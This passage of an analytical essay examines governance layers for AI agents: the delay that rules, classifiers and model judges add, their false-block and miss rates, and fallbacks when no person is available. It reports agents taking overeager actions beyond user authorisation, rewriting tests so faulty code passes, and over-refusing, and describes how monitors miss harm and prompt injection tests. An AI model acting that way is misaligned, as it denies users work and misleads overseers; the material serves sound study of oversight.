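Yang also tested a combination in which rules block the obvious dangers and a judge examines everything else. On a second set of 630 commands, the combination had a median delay of only 8.6 ms, although each call to the judge took about 1.6 seconds. The median was low because more than half of the commands in the set were dangerous, and the rules settled about half the cases without the judge. In ordinary work nearly every command is harmless, so nearly all of them would have to wait for the judge.

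The same thing happened with NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that uses a language model to check requests and answers. The blogger zihaoliu compared response times with and without it in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*. The median rose by 443 ms, or about 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. But harmless requests took 600 to 960 ms longer, while blunt attacks got slightly faster answers because the toolkit rejected them before the main model started work. Half of the test requests were attacks, so a company whose users are nearly all honest should plan for the delay on harmless requests, not the overall median. zihaoliu sent the requests one at a time, 40 seconds apart, and expects longer delays under real traffic.

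### What each setting can absorb

A voice assistant has very little time for a check. Stivers and colleagues, in *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (2009), found that speakers of ten languages take about 200 ms on average to answer a question. A voice assistant is often slower than that even without a check, because it has to recognise the speech and generate a reply. A classifier that takes 20 to 40 ms would add a tenth to a fifth of the natural pause. A judge that takes 1.3 seconds would add more than six times that pause, and a caller might start to repeat the question.

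Written chat allows more time. *Persona Guardrail* limits the check to a fixed fraction of the application's total response time, which works out to under 100 ms for 90 percent of checks. Its classifier stays within that limit at up to 50 requests a second. The classifier in *Reflex-Guard* would usually meet the limit too, but its slowest checks take more than three times as long.

Agents that write code or use office software can wait longer still because, as Tallam notes, their steps can take several seconds. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an agent step took 3.75 seconds, and Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, added 0.15 seconds, or 4 percent. The model that reasons first added 42 percent, which a programmer would notice but could probably accept for risky commands.

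Road traffic is a harder case because a late message can be dangerous. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) allows 150 ms for checks that run on roadside equipment. Its combination of rules, a classifier, a constrained language model and several judges finished within 118 ms in 95 percent of cases, while large models in a central data centre took about four seconds. This suggests that a judge can take less than a second if it runs close to where the system acts. But the length of the delay in the other 5 percent of cases also matters for road safety.

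### Robot control loops

A robot arm can't spend its whole 20 ms interval on a check, since it also has to read its sensors, calculate the next movement and send the command. The rules Yang timed would take about a tenth of the interval. The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* would miss the deadline about half the time, even if the whole interval were available for the check.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay that checks added to whole tasks performed by simulated household robots. Fixed rules added almost no delay per task, a single classifier added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and checks that called large language models added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. The robots chose from 17 ready-made skills, so each action covered far more than one 20 ms command. These figures therefore apply to checks on a plan or a skill, and checking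 every motor command would add much more delay.

This suggests dividing the checks by speed. Suppose a user asks a kitchen robot to put the kettle on the stove. Before the arm moves, a model judge can take a second or two to examine the plan, and might detect that the kettle is electric and would melt. Once the arm is moving, the judge is too slow to respond if a child reaches towards the stove, so fixed rules check each command against limits on speed, force and distance from the nearest person. Those rules wouldn't catch the problem with the kettle.

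Once the judge has approved the plan, neither check would notice a change that no rule measures, such as a tea towel falling onto the burner. A slower monitor could look for such changes during the movement. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated robots whose conditions drifted out of bounds during a task. Monitoring reduced the share of cases in which the robots carried on unsafely from 100 percent to 22 percent. Because the monitor is an asynchronous check, the robot may already have done some damage by the time it stops.

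A robot that plans its movements a second ahead gives the layer more time. While the arm carries out one second's worth of commands, a classifier can examine the next 50 as a batch. But the arm then acts on old information. If the robot plans each batch while carrying out the one before, the last command in a batch relies on sensor readings nearly two seconds old.

### Two hundred checks in a row

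The delay from a quick check can add up over a long task, for example when an agent takes 200 actions one after another and each has to wait for its check.

| Delay per check | Typical checker | Delay added to the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | Fixed rules | 0.2 seconds |
| 50 ms | Classifier on a GPU | 10 seconds |
| 1.3 seconds | Model judge | 4 minutes 20 seconds |
| 30 seconds | Person who answers at once | 1 hour 40 minutes |

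At 3.75 seconds a step, the agent would need 12.5 minutes for the work alone. The judge would add about a third, or four minutes, and the person would make the task nine times as long. Whether the delay matters depends on who is waiting. Four extra minutes make no difference to a job that runs overnight, but a programmer watching the screen might switch the checks off.

The company could also use the judge only for actions it can't undo. About 0.8 percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, 200 actions would include one or two, and judging only those would add about two seconds. Fixed rules would still have to identify the irreversible actions.

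The slowest checks deserve separate attention because long tasks are likely to meet them. If 1 check in 100 is slow, and slow checks occur independently, the chance that a task of 200 actions meets at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87 percent. A delay that looks rare to the engineers who run the classifier is something most users with long tasks will experience. To bring the chance down to 5 percent, no more than about 1 check in 3,900 could be slow.

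For an office agent, a slow check is only an annoyance. With the classifier in *Reflex-Guard*, it means waiting a third of a second instead of a twenty-fifth. A slow check matters more if the layer has a strict time limit and refuses any action whose check runs over. With the limit set at the 99th percentile of check times, 87 percent of these tasks would have at least one harmless action refused because its check took too long.

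Slow checks tend to cluster when many requests arrive at once, so some tasks would have several and others none. The 87 percent, which assumes slow checks are independent, therefore overestimates how many tasks are affected, but the affected tasks are delayed more. A company can measure the effect by testing the layer at its peak traffic.

### Trading as the test case

Electronic trading should be the best example of a business too fast for a governance layer. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied races on the London Stock Exchange, in which several firms react to the same news and only the first gets the trade. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Tallam's rules, the fastest in the table apart from Microsoft's, would take most or all of that time.

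Yet American law requires checks before every such order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, after some brokers had let customers send unchecked orders straight to the exchange. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. It requires automated controls that stop an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker, not the customer, generally has to control these checks, just as a governance layer should be outside the agent's reach.

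The checks are fast because they are simple arithmetic. Let p be the order's price, p₀ the latest market price, q the number of shares and E the value of the positions the customer already holds. A broker might allow a purchase only if

|p − p₀| / p₀ ≤ 5%, q ≤ 20,000 and E + p·q ≤ L

where L is the customer's limit. Suppose a trading program wants to buy 10,000 shares at $52 when the market price is $50. The price is 4 percent from the market and the size is within range, so the order passes the first two tests. It is worth $520,000, however, and if the customer already holds $1.6 million against a limit of $2 million, the third test stops it. The broker needs only a few numbers, all of which it can keep in memory, and firms can build the calculation into specialised chips.

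Because the law requires every broker to check, no broker loses a race merely because it checks, although it may lose to one whose checks are faster.

These tests can't show whether an order makes sense. A program that misreads a headline and buys shares in the wrong company would pass all three if it stayed within its limits. The tests also can't detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others, intending to cancel them, because an order doesn't reveal what the trader will do next. Firms have to look for such behaviour afterwards, so the rule requires that surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately, which makes those staff an asynchronous check.

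### What happened at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a missing check proved costly for Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function, unused for years, and the new software's signals switched it on. The function kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered that earlier ones had gone through.

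In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted long and short positions and lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

Checking the price and size of each order would probably not have helped much, because Knight's trades averaged roughly 100 shares, an ordinary amount. The error showed in the total, which was about 397 million shares. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but it had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. At the average rate that morning, the account would have reached the limit in about a second.

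Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made it worse. An automatic limit could have halted the orders even if nobody understood the cause.

Knight's router was ordinary software, but the lesson applies to any program that can repeat an action faster than people can follow. Trading is one of the fastest businesses in existence, and a governance layer is compulsory there, so speed alone is no reason to go without one. But De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz are right that a fast deployment may have to give something up. It would lose any judgement that can't be expressed as a few comparisons.

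### Ways to save time

A company that wants a check to use more judgement than the available time allows can try to make the check faster or hide the delay, but both methods have drawbacks.

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to run the check near the agent. Yang estimates that a round trip to a remote model takes 200 to 600 ms, which is longer than most classifiers need for the check itself. A local check avoids the round trip, but the company has to buy the hardware and may have to use a smaller model to fit it. Local copies of the rules can also fall out of date, and a spending cap that covers several sites still needs a shared counter, which brings back the network delay.

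Caching means storing the result of earlier work for reuse. The safest kind stores only the model's processing of text that stays the same between checks. *Persona Guardrail* does this with its instructions, so each check processes only the new request or answer. The only drawback is that the instructions must be processed again if they change.

Storing verdicts saves more time but is riskier, because a safe action can later become harmful. For example, deleting a test database is harmless until somebody moves customer records into it. Yang's judge can reuse a verdict if nothing in the conversation has changed, and can read only the new parts if something has. Reading only the new parts reduces computation in long sessions, but the judge might miss a danger that depends on an earlier message.

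A model can also save time by writing less. The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* produces a single word, allow or block. Chen and colleagues' guard still reasons first, but it gives its decision before writing the explanation, so the agent can continue without waiting for it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* replaces the written reasoning with internal calculations. Its model reached a verdict 133 times as fast as the same group's earlier model when handling one prompt at a time. A reviewer can ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning for blocking something, and it was still 3.5 times as fast with that step. However, the reconstruction may not accurately describe how the model decided, which matters if a customer appeals.

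### Checking in parallel

Running the check alongside the agent can avoid any added delay. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested several checks on a second GPU while the main model wrote an answer of 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Every check finished before the answer did, so none added delay. The checks did need extra memory, with Llama Guard alone using about 140 gigabytes on the second GPU.

Running the agent's step and the check one after the other takes the sum of their times, but if they run together and the result is held until both finish, the total is only the longer of the two. For a step of 3.75 seconds and a check of 1.57 seconds, running them together cuts the total from 5.32 seconds to 3.75.

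Running a check in parallel with the agent saves much more time on requests than on actions, because the check can't start until there is something to inspect. A customer's message is there from the start, so the agent can work while the check runs. A check on a refund can't start until the agent has written the refund call, and by then the agent only has to send it.

It is also safe only if the system holds back the agent's actions until the verdict arrives. According to OpenAI's documentation, its Agents SDK runs checks on incoming requests in parallel with the agent by default. If the check takes 1.3 seconds and the agent issues a refund after 0.9, the money is gone 0.4 seconds before the verdict. A developer can avoid this by setting "run_in_parallel" to false, which makes the agent wait, or by letting the agent read and plan in the meantime and putting a separate synchronous check in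 front of the refund tool. The second option causes less delay because only the refund has to wait.

AgentGuard offers an asynchronous mode for busy systems, which delivers each message first and quarantines it later if the classifier finds a high risk. A late quarantine may be good enough when agents only exchange drafts, but it can't stop a payment if the second agent pays an invoice as soon as it receives the message.

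### Checking output as it streams

Chat services usually show an answer word by word. The arrangement in *HE-Guardrail* would add a delay for them, because they would have to hold back the first words until the verdict was ready. They can instead check the answer in pieces and release each piece once it passes.

Speech is slow enough to leave time for checks. A voice assistant that speaks 150 words a minute takes four seconds to say ten words. If it generates text faster than it speaks, the layer has almost four seconds to check the next ten words while the caller listens to the previous ten, which is enough even for a model judge. Only the check on the first ten words causes a noticeable delay, so the assistant could begin with a short stock phrase that needs no check, such as "Let me look at that".

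Smaller pieces shorten the first wait but give the checker less context. "Mix the two bottles" is harmless in a recipe and dangerous in advice on cleaning a bathroom, and the words that show which is meant may come in the next piece. A checker that rereads the whole answer so far with each new piece will catch the problem eventually, but by then someone using a voice assistant has already heard the beginning. A chat window can delete the text, though the user may already have read it.

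A tool call is different because it has no effect until it is complete. The layer can start work as soon as the agent has written the function's name. If the function issues refunds, for example, the layer can fetch the customer's payment history while the agent fills in the amount. It may then need only a comparison to decide, and the shop hasn't paid anything yet.

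## Whether the check stops enough harm without blocking useful work

A check that finishes in time can still block too much useful work. A rule that refuses every refund takes about a millionth of a second and stops all refund fraud, but it also denies refunds to honest customers. A useful check needs both a low miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through) and a low false block rate (the share of harmless actions it stops). Making a check stricter usually lowers its miss rate and raises its false block rate.

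### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published auto mode's false-block and miss rates in March 2026. It measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions. One set was 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The other was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

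| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can cancel a block but never add one. It cancelled about 95 percent of the wrongful blocks, but also about 11 percent of the correct blocks on overeager actions, which lowered the share of those actions stopped from 93.4 to 83 percent.

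Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the stored history of the code. The first stage blocks uncertain cases, but a model that reasons about the same command may treat the user's words as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

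The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. (The first stage's 6.6 percent isn't a whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

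### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. At Anthropic's published rates, the results would be:

| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 9 of 10 | About 849 of 9,990 | 1% |
| Both stages | About 8 of 10 | About 40 of 9,990 | 17% |

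Even with both stages, about five in six blocks would be mistakes, although the classifier stops only one harmless action in 250. This happens because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false block rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

With both stages, the share would rise to 68 percent if one action in 100 were harmful, and fall to 2 percent if one in 10,000 were.

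The harm rate in this example is an assumption. The two error rates also come from different samples, one of ordinary work and one of selected dangerous actions. A company's own agents may produce a different mix of ordinary and dangerous actions.

Using the first stage alone would stop about one more harmful action but wrongly block about 809 more actions. That could be worthwhile if the harmful action were like one that Anthropic reports from its own offices, where an agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. It would not be worthwhile if the agent were only deleting a file that anyone could restore.

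The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge a check by how often it blocks something. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, sees at least one block in about 10 percent of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 25 checked actions has about a 10 percent chance of a wrongful block even if the agent never attempts anything harmful. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were rightly blocked.

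Test results can hide how much useful work a filter blocks. zihaoliu compared two chatbot filters and found that one blocked none of the harmless test prompts and the other blocked 2.5 percent. The second filter made the model label every request safe or unsafe, so when the model was unsure, it could label a question about how to "kill a zombie process" (a routine computing task) unsafe. zihaoliu notes that more than 99 percent of real traffic is typically harmless, compared with half of the test prompts, so a 2.5 percent rate could mean thousands of wrongly blocked users a day.

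Harm may also be rare because the model already resists it. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only about one attack in 1,100 (0.09 percent) succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the check could have prevented no more than that. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and the check might prevent more attacks if they were written for the newer ones.

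### Ambiguous consent

Misses and false blocks both become more common when a request leaves its limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 such requests. Each made the user's goal clear but didn't specify the target, how far the change could reach or how much risk was acceptable.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the classifier checked 160 of them. It missed 70.3 percent of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the others. Because it blocked bad and good actions at about the same rate, a block gave almost no information about whether the action was acceptable. The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project, which skipped the classifier. Including them raised the miss rate to 81 percent.

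Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. A programmer who names the exact branch to delete should get results closer to Anthropic's. But people often give instructions like "cancel my job" without thinking about which other jobs might match. The agent can't infer a limit the user never set by reasoning about the command, so it would have to ask.

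OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar check, in which a second agent decides whether to allow actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out. Anthropic's classifier likewise missed overeager actions three times as often as data leaks. Sending a password to a stranger is wrong in nearly every context, while deleting a branch may be exactly what the user wanted. In OpenAI's results, however, the rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2 percent, about the same as for overeager actions, once it includes attempts to delete or tamper with data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor.

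### What a wrongful block costs

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent looks for another route, so the block usually adds one retry. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar procedure for Codex. The agent must not use a workaround to get the same result, but it can continue with a safer alternative or ask the user. The user can also approve one retry of the exact action, although the reviewer may refuse it again.

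Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280, which needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The sandbox does much to keep the check from blocking useful work, because the reviewer can't wrongly refuse an action it never reviews.

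The example doesn't show how many of the seven refusals were mistakes. In a separate test, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests that users had approved. That test treats users as always right, so refusing a dangerous command that a user had carelessly approved would count against the reviewer.

Some designs end the task instead. Without a user interface, auto mode can't return to manual approval after repeated blocks, so it terminates the program. Codex aborts its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. In a design from *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent gets a limited number of retries with feedback. If it uses them all, the layer blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

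The difference matters most in long tasks. If the classifier checks 200 harmless actions and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of them, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The average task needs less than one extra step if each block leads to one retry, but more than half of these harmless tasks would fail if the first block ended the task. At the first stage's rate of 8.5 percent, a task that could continue after each block would be wrongly blocked 17 times on average, and practically none would finish if the first block ended them.

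Wrongful blocks tend to fall on particular kinds of work, though this calculation assumes they occur at random. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a model to check tool calls and sorted the model's errors by cause. Legitimate uses of sensitive tools accounted for 43.6 percent of its wrongful blocks. Another 25.7 percent were cases where the agent came across something suspicious and handled it safely.

An agent that prepares payroll has to open salary records, so a check that wrongly blocks its first request will probably block the second and third too. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but this agent could reach the three-block limit within its first few steps. An average false block rate would hide the problem, because agents that never touch sensitive records would rarely be blocked.

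### Whether agents still finish their tasks

The most direct way to measure how much a check interferes with useful work is to give agents the same tasks with and without it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEANGUARD* with a gate based on fixed rules. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the gate's decisions follow from them. Agents running on five Qwen models of different sizes each handled 278 simulated customer service tasks for shops, airlines and phone companies.

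Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of the 1,390 conversations. With the gate they carried out none. The effect on completed tasks depended on what the agent learned from a refusal:

| | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% |
| Gate that only refuses | 68.9% |
| Gate that gives the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

When the gate refused calls without explanation, the agents completed about 53 fewer tasks, nearly twice the number of conversations in which ungated agents are known to have broken a rule. When it explained its refusals, they completed about 25 fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations also cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents spent less time repeating calls that could not succeed. An organization that already has a rule-based gate could probably add explanations easily, since the gate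 already identifies which rule a call broke.

Sankar and colleagues also ran a much stricter version, which let agents read records but not change anything, on a benchmark of attacks. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user gives the harmful instruction, fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because most of those tasks required a change, such as booking a trip. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and there the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

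A gate can also help correct a plan instead of refusing it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that guards that mostly block tend to stop the user's task along with the attack. Its own guard can also tell the agent how to revise a plan that an attacker has influenced. On one of its benchmarks, agents with this guard completed more tasks in every setting than agents with the blocking guards, and attacks still rarely succeeded.

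Each system's developers tested it themselves, on simulated tasks. Sankar and colleagues also wrote the rules for the tasks they tested, so a company whose rules fit its tasks less well would probably lose more useful work.

### Governance by instruction

Some companies put their rules in the agent's prompt instead of building a gate. An instruction can't stop a call, but it might prevent the agent from proposing a bad one. In *AgentGuard* (unrelated to the message filter of the same name), Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 recorded failures of programming agents into 15 such rules. The agent loads the ones relevant to its current step. They ran 100 new tasks three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes, fell from 69.0 to 26.7 percent, and task completion rose from 21.7 to 35.0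 percent.

Every task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, so ordinary work would leave less room for improvement. Still, the result shows governance can help an agent finish its work. Dai and Wang say the main remaining problem is excessive refusal.

Johnson and Naimi (2026) found in *When Agent Governance Helps* that the benefit varies widely with the model and the task. They added a general procedure of about 5,200 characters to the prompts of agents doing simulated healthcare administration. The procedure set out how to work through a case and which decisions an agent must not make alone. The benchmark has 25 tasks in each of three areas: prior authorisation (asking an insurer to approve a treatment), utilisation management (the insurer's review of such requests) and care management (coordinating a patient's ongoing care).

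With Claude Opus 4.8, the procedure raised the share of completed tasks from 24 to 40 percent in prior authorisation and from 8 to 16 percent in utilisation management. Results with other models were mixed. The next table shows the change in their average score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and includes credit for partly finished work.

| Model | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Care management |
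|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.056 | −0.248 | – |
| Kimi 2.7-code | +0.056 | −0.021 | −0.188 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.014 | +0.006 | +0.007 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | −0.114 | +0.077 | – |

Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure competes with the task for the model's attention, so it helps only models with capacity to spare. One result supports this. The full procedure cut the smaller Qwen model's completed tasks from two in 20 to one, while a one-sentence instruction to confirm that its changes had been saved raised them to four. But spare capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, had the largest loss in the table.

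The procedure's wording may be part of the problem. It told agents to drive each case to its "correct terminal status", which seems to have encouraged some to submit requests they should have held back. When Johnson and Naimi rewrote that passage to list refusal and escalation as equally complete outcomes, the score on one persistently difficult task went from 0 to 1.

These results are tentative because each comparison used 5 to 25 tasks, and the agent usually tried each task once. The rise from 24 to 40 percent is a difference of four tasks. The clearest gains were in prior authorisation with Gemini and Kimi, where five more tasks succeeded and none got worse. Even if the procedure had no effect, five changes would all go in the same direction, for better or worse, about 6 percent of the time.

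The experiment also tested only instructions, with no external gate, enforced policy or human approval, so its results can't be used to estimate how any of those would affect an agent's work. A gate avoids the suspected cause of the harm because it takes up none of the model's attention until it refuses something. But unlike an instruction, a gate can wrongly stop an action the agent had good reason to take.

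### When the checker knows less than the agent

Specialised work is hard to check because the checker may not have the facts that make an action right or wrong. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to look for rule violations that their gate had allowed. The conversations it flagged included 18 in which an agent had switched on roaming for a phone customer. The gate had allowed this because its records showed that the customer's line was abroad, but the model's judgement did not take that evidence into account. If the model had been used as a synchronous check, it would have blocked these actions and left 18 travellers without service.

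Checkers also miss harm when they lack the relevant knowledge. In *StepGuard*'s analysis, 17.5 percent of the misses came from misunderstanding what a tool does or failing to spot its malicious use. A general-purpose checker might flag a database deletion but miss a wrong billing code or a drug dose that is too high for a child. The agent may have the patient's chart and the hospital's handbook, while the checker has only a single line with the code or dose.

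Giving the checker more facts can help it catch more attacks. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

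More information can also make a check worse. When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier missed more overeager actions. A company might therefore do better to add selected facts from a reliable source, such as the patient's weight from the hospital's records, than to pass on everything the agent has read.

Checking is much easier when a decision depends on a few recorded facts. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested a rule on 166 profiles of new employees, 43 of which required a person's approval under company policy. Without the rule, one language model rated such profiles as risky but sent none of the 43 to a person. The rule corrected all 43 decisions and added no unnecessary approvals. Another model sent too many profiles for approval, and the rule couldn't fix that because it could only make the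 outcome stricter.

The perfect score is unsurprising, because the rule applies the same policy that defines which profiles need approval. Many business decisions are of this kind, and for them a fixed rule can be both faster and more accurate than a model. But the rule depends on its input, so if someone enters an administrator as an ordinary clerk, the new account goes through without approval.

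## What a layer can do when no person is available

Pacella and colleagues' rule corrected all 43 decisions by sending the profiles to a person. If the same system created accounts overnight with no reviewer on duty, the profiles would wait in a queue. The claim that full autonomy defeats a governance layer rests on this problem. With nobody to ask, the layer can refuse every case it can't decide, which may make the agent useless, or allow them all, which may leave the layer with no purpose.

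*Governing AI that actually listens*, Mavračić's opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, draws the opposite conclusion. In one example, a medical device reads a patient's glucose at 2 a.m. and decides whether to give insulin. Checklists and later reviews can't affect that decision, so the rules have to be built into the device. The layer might block a risky dose and alert a clinician. Mavračić, who directs a company called Symbiotic Dynamics, offers no measurements, and the example leaves open what the device should do until the clinician responds.

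### Choosing the answer in advance

If nobody will be available, the operator has to choose a fallback beforehand for every kind of case the layer can't decide. In McCann's simulated refunds, the layer escalated 112 of 847 actions. If it had refused all of those 112, half of the agent's actions would have gone through, compared with 63 percent if it had allowed them all. The operator could instead have the layer allow small account credits, which the shop can reverse, and hold payments to a new card until morning.

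Auto mode has to work this way when programmers run Claude Code from a script, with no user interface. There, the process ends after three refusals in a row, or 20 in total. Anthropic describes this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

The limit of 20 blocks could also end a long, harmless job. At auto mode's published false block rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would reach 20 wrongful blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. Few coding tasks need that many, but an agent that works for days might. OpenAI's Codex avoids most of this problem by counting only the refusals in its last 50 reviews, though it also has a separate limit on consecutive refusals.

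Ending the process is safe for most coding jobs because the files stay as they are and the work is only delayed by a night. An exception is a database that the agent has half converted to a new format, which may be unusable until somebody finishes the conversion. The usual remedy is to make the change as a single transaction, so that the database either completes all of it or undoes all of it.

### When stopping does harm

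For machines that control something physical, stopping can be as dangerous as carrying on.

| System | Effect of simply stopping | Typical fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | The work waits | End the process |
| Automated car | It may block a lane or be hit from behind | Slow down and stop somewhere safer |
| Insulin pump | Blood sugar rises, and the patient may be in danger within hours | Pause insulin briefly, or return to a preset rate |
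| Spacecraft | It may lose power or contact with Earth | Point the solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions |

Except for the coding agent's, these fallbacks are actions, which need working sensors and equipment. They can therefore go wrong too.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex design from the 1990s pairs a complex controller, which performs better but which nobody can prove is safe, with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor gives control to the simple controller before the complex one can put the system in a state the simple one couldn't recover from. Qin and colleagues cite Simplex as a forerunner of their own layer for robots, which also keeps authority outside the agent.

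Let x be the system's current state, u the complex controller's next command and w any disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still reach safety. The command may go ahead only if

f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every w that engineers expect

where f gives the state after the command. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, R contains the states in which it can still brake in time. If v is its speed, b its braking deceleration and t the delay before the brakes act, the distance to the obstacle must be more than

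v·t + v²/(2b)

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 12 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second it needs 44 metres. The complex controller can drive without restriction until the gap shrinks to the stopping distance, when the simple controller brakes. The monitor needs no information about why the complex controller chose its route, and no person has to be available.

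Lui Sha, one of the design's developers, gave the Boeing 777 as an example in 2001. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its backup uses control laws from the older 747.

Simplex depends on knowing R. If ice reduces the car's braking to 1 metre per second squared, the 12 metres become 52, and a monitor that assumes a dry road will switch far too late. A monitor whose sensors miss the obstacle won't switch at all.

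For an office agent, no equation describes which states of a company's records are recoverable. The nearest equivalent to the simple controller is a fixed shutdown routine that completes or undoes the current transaction, saves the work and revokes the agent's credentials.

### Insulin pumps at night

A trial of insulin pumps provides good evidence that an automatic fallback can help people while they sleep. Bergenstal and colleagues studied 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had a history of low blood sugar at night (New England Journal of Medicine, 2013). For three months, one group used a pump that stopped insulin for up to two hours when a sensor reading fell to a set threshold. The other group used a pump and sensor without this feature.

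Low blood sugar at night was about 32 percent less frequent in the group with the automatic stop. A measure that combined how low blood sugar fell and for how long was 37.5 percent lower in that group. The four people who had a severe episode were all in the other group, though four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition that a lack of insulin can cause.

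The two-hour limit is important because a faulty sensor could otherwise cut off insulin all night. The pump has a fallback for its fallback.

These pumps followed a fixed rule about one number, so the trial doesn't show how well a layer would supervise an AI system that calculates every dose. But the same rule could be placed between such a system and the pump, and would do much of what Mavračić proposes. The rule couldn't correct a system that gives too little insulin, because refusing doses makes that worse. Many pumps that adjust doses automatically return to a preset rate if they lose the sensor signal, which partly solves this problem.

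### Automated cars in traffic

In automated driving, the fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition. J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, describes this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 of the standard's six levels of automation, the car can prompt a person in it to take over, but at level 4 it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It needs to select the best place to stop for the situation, either in its lane or at the side of the road.

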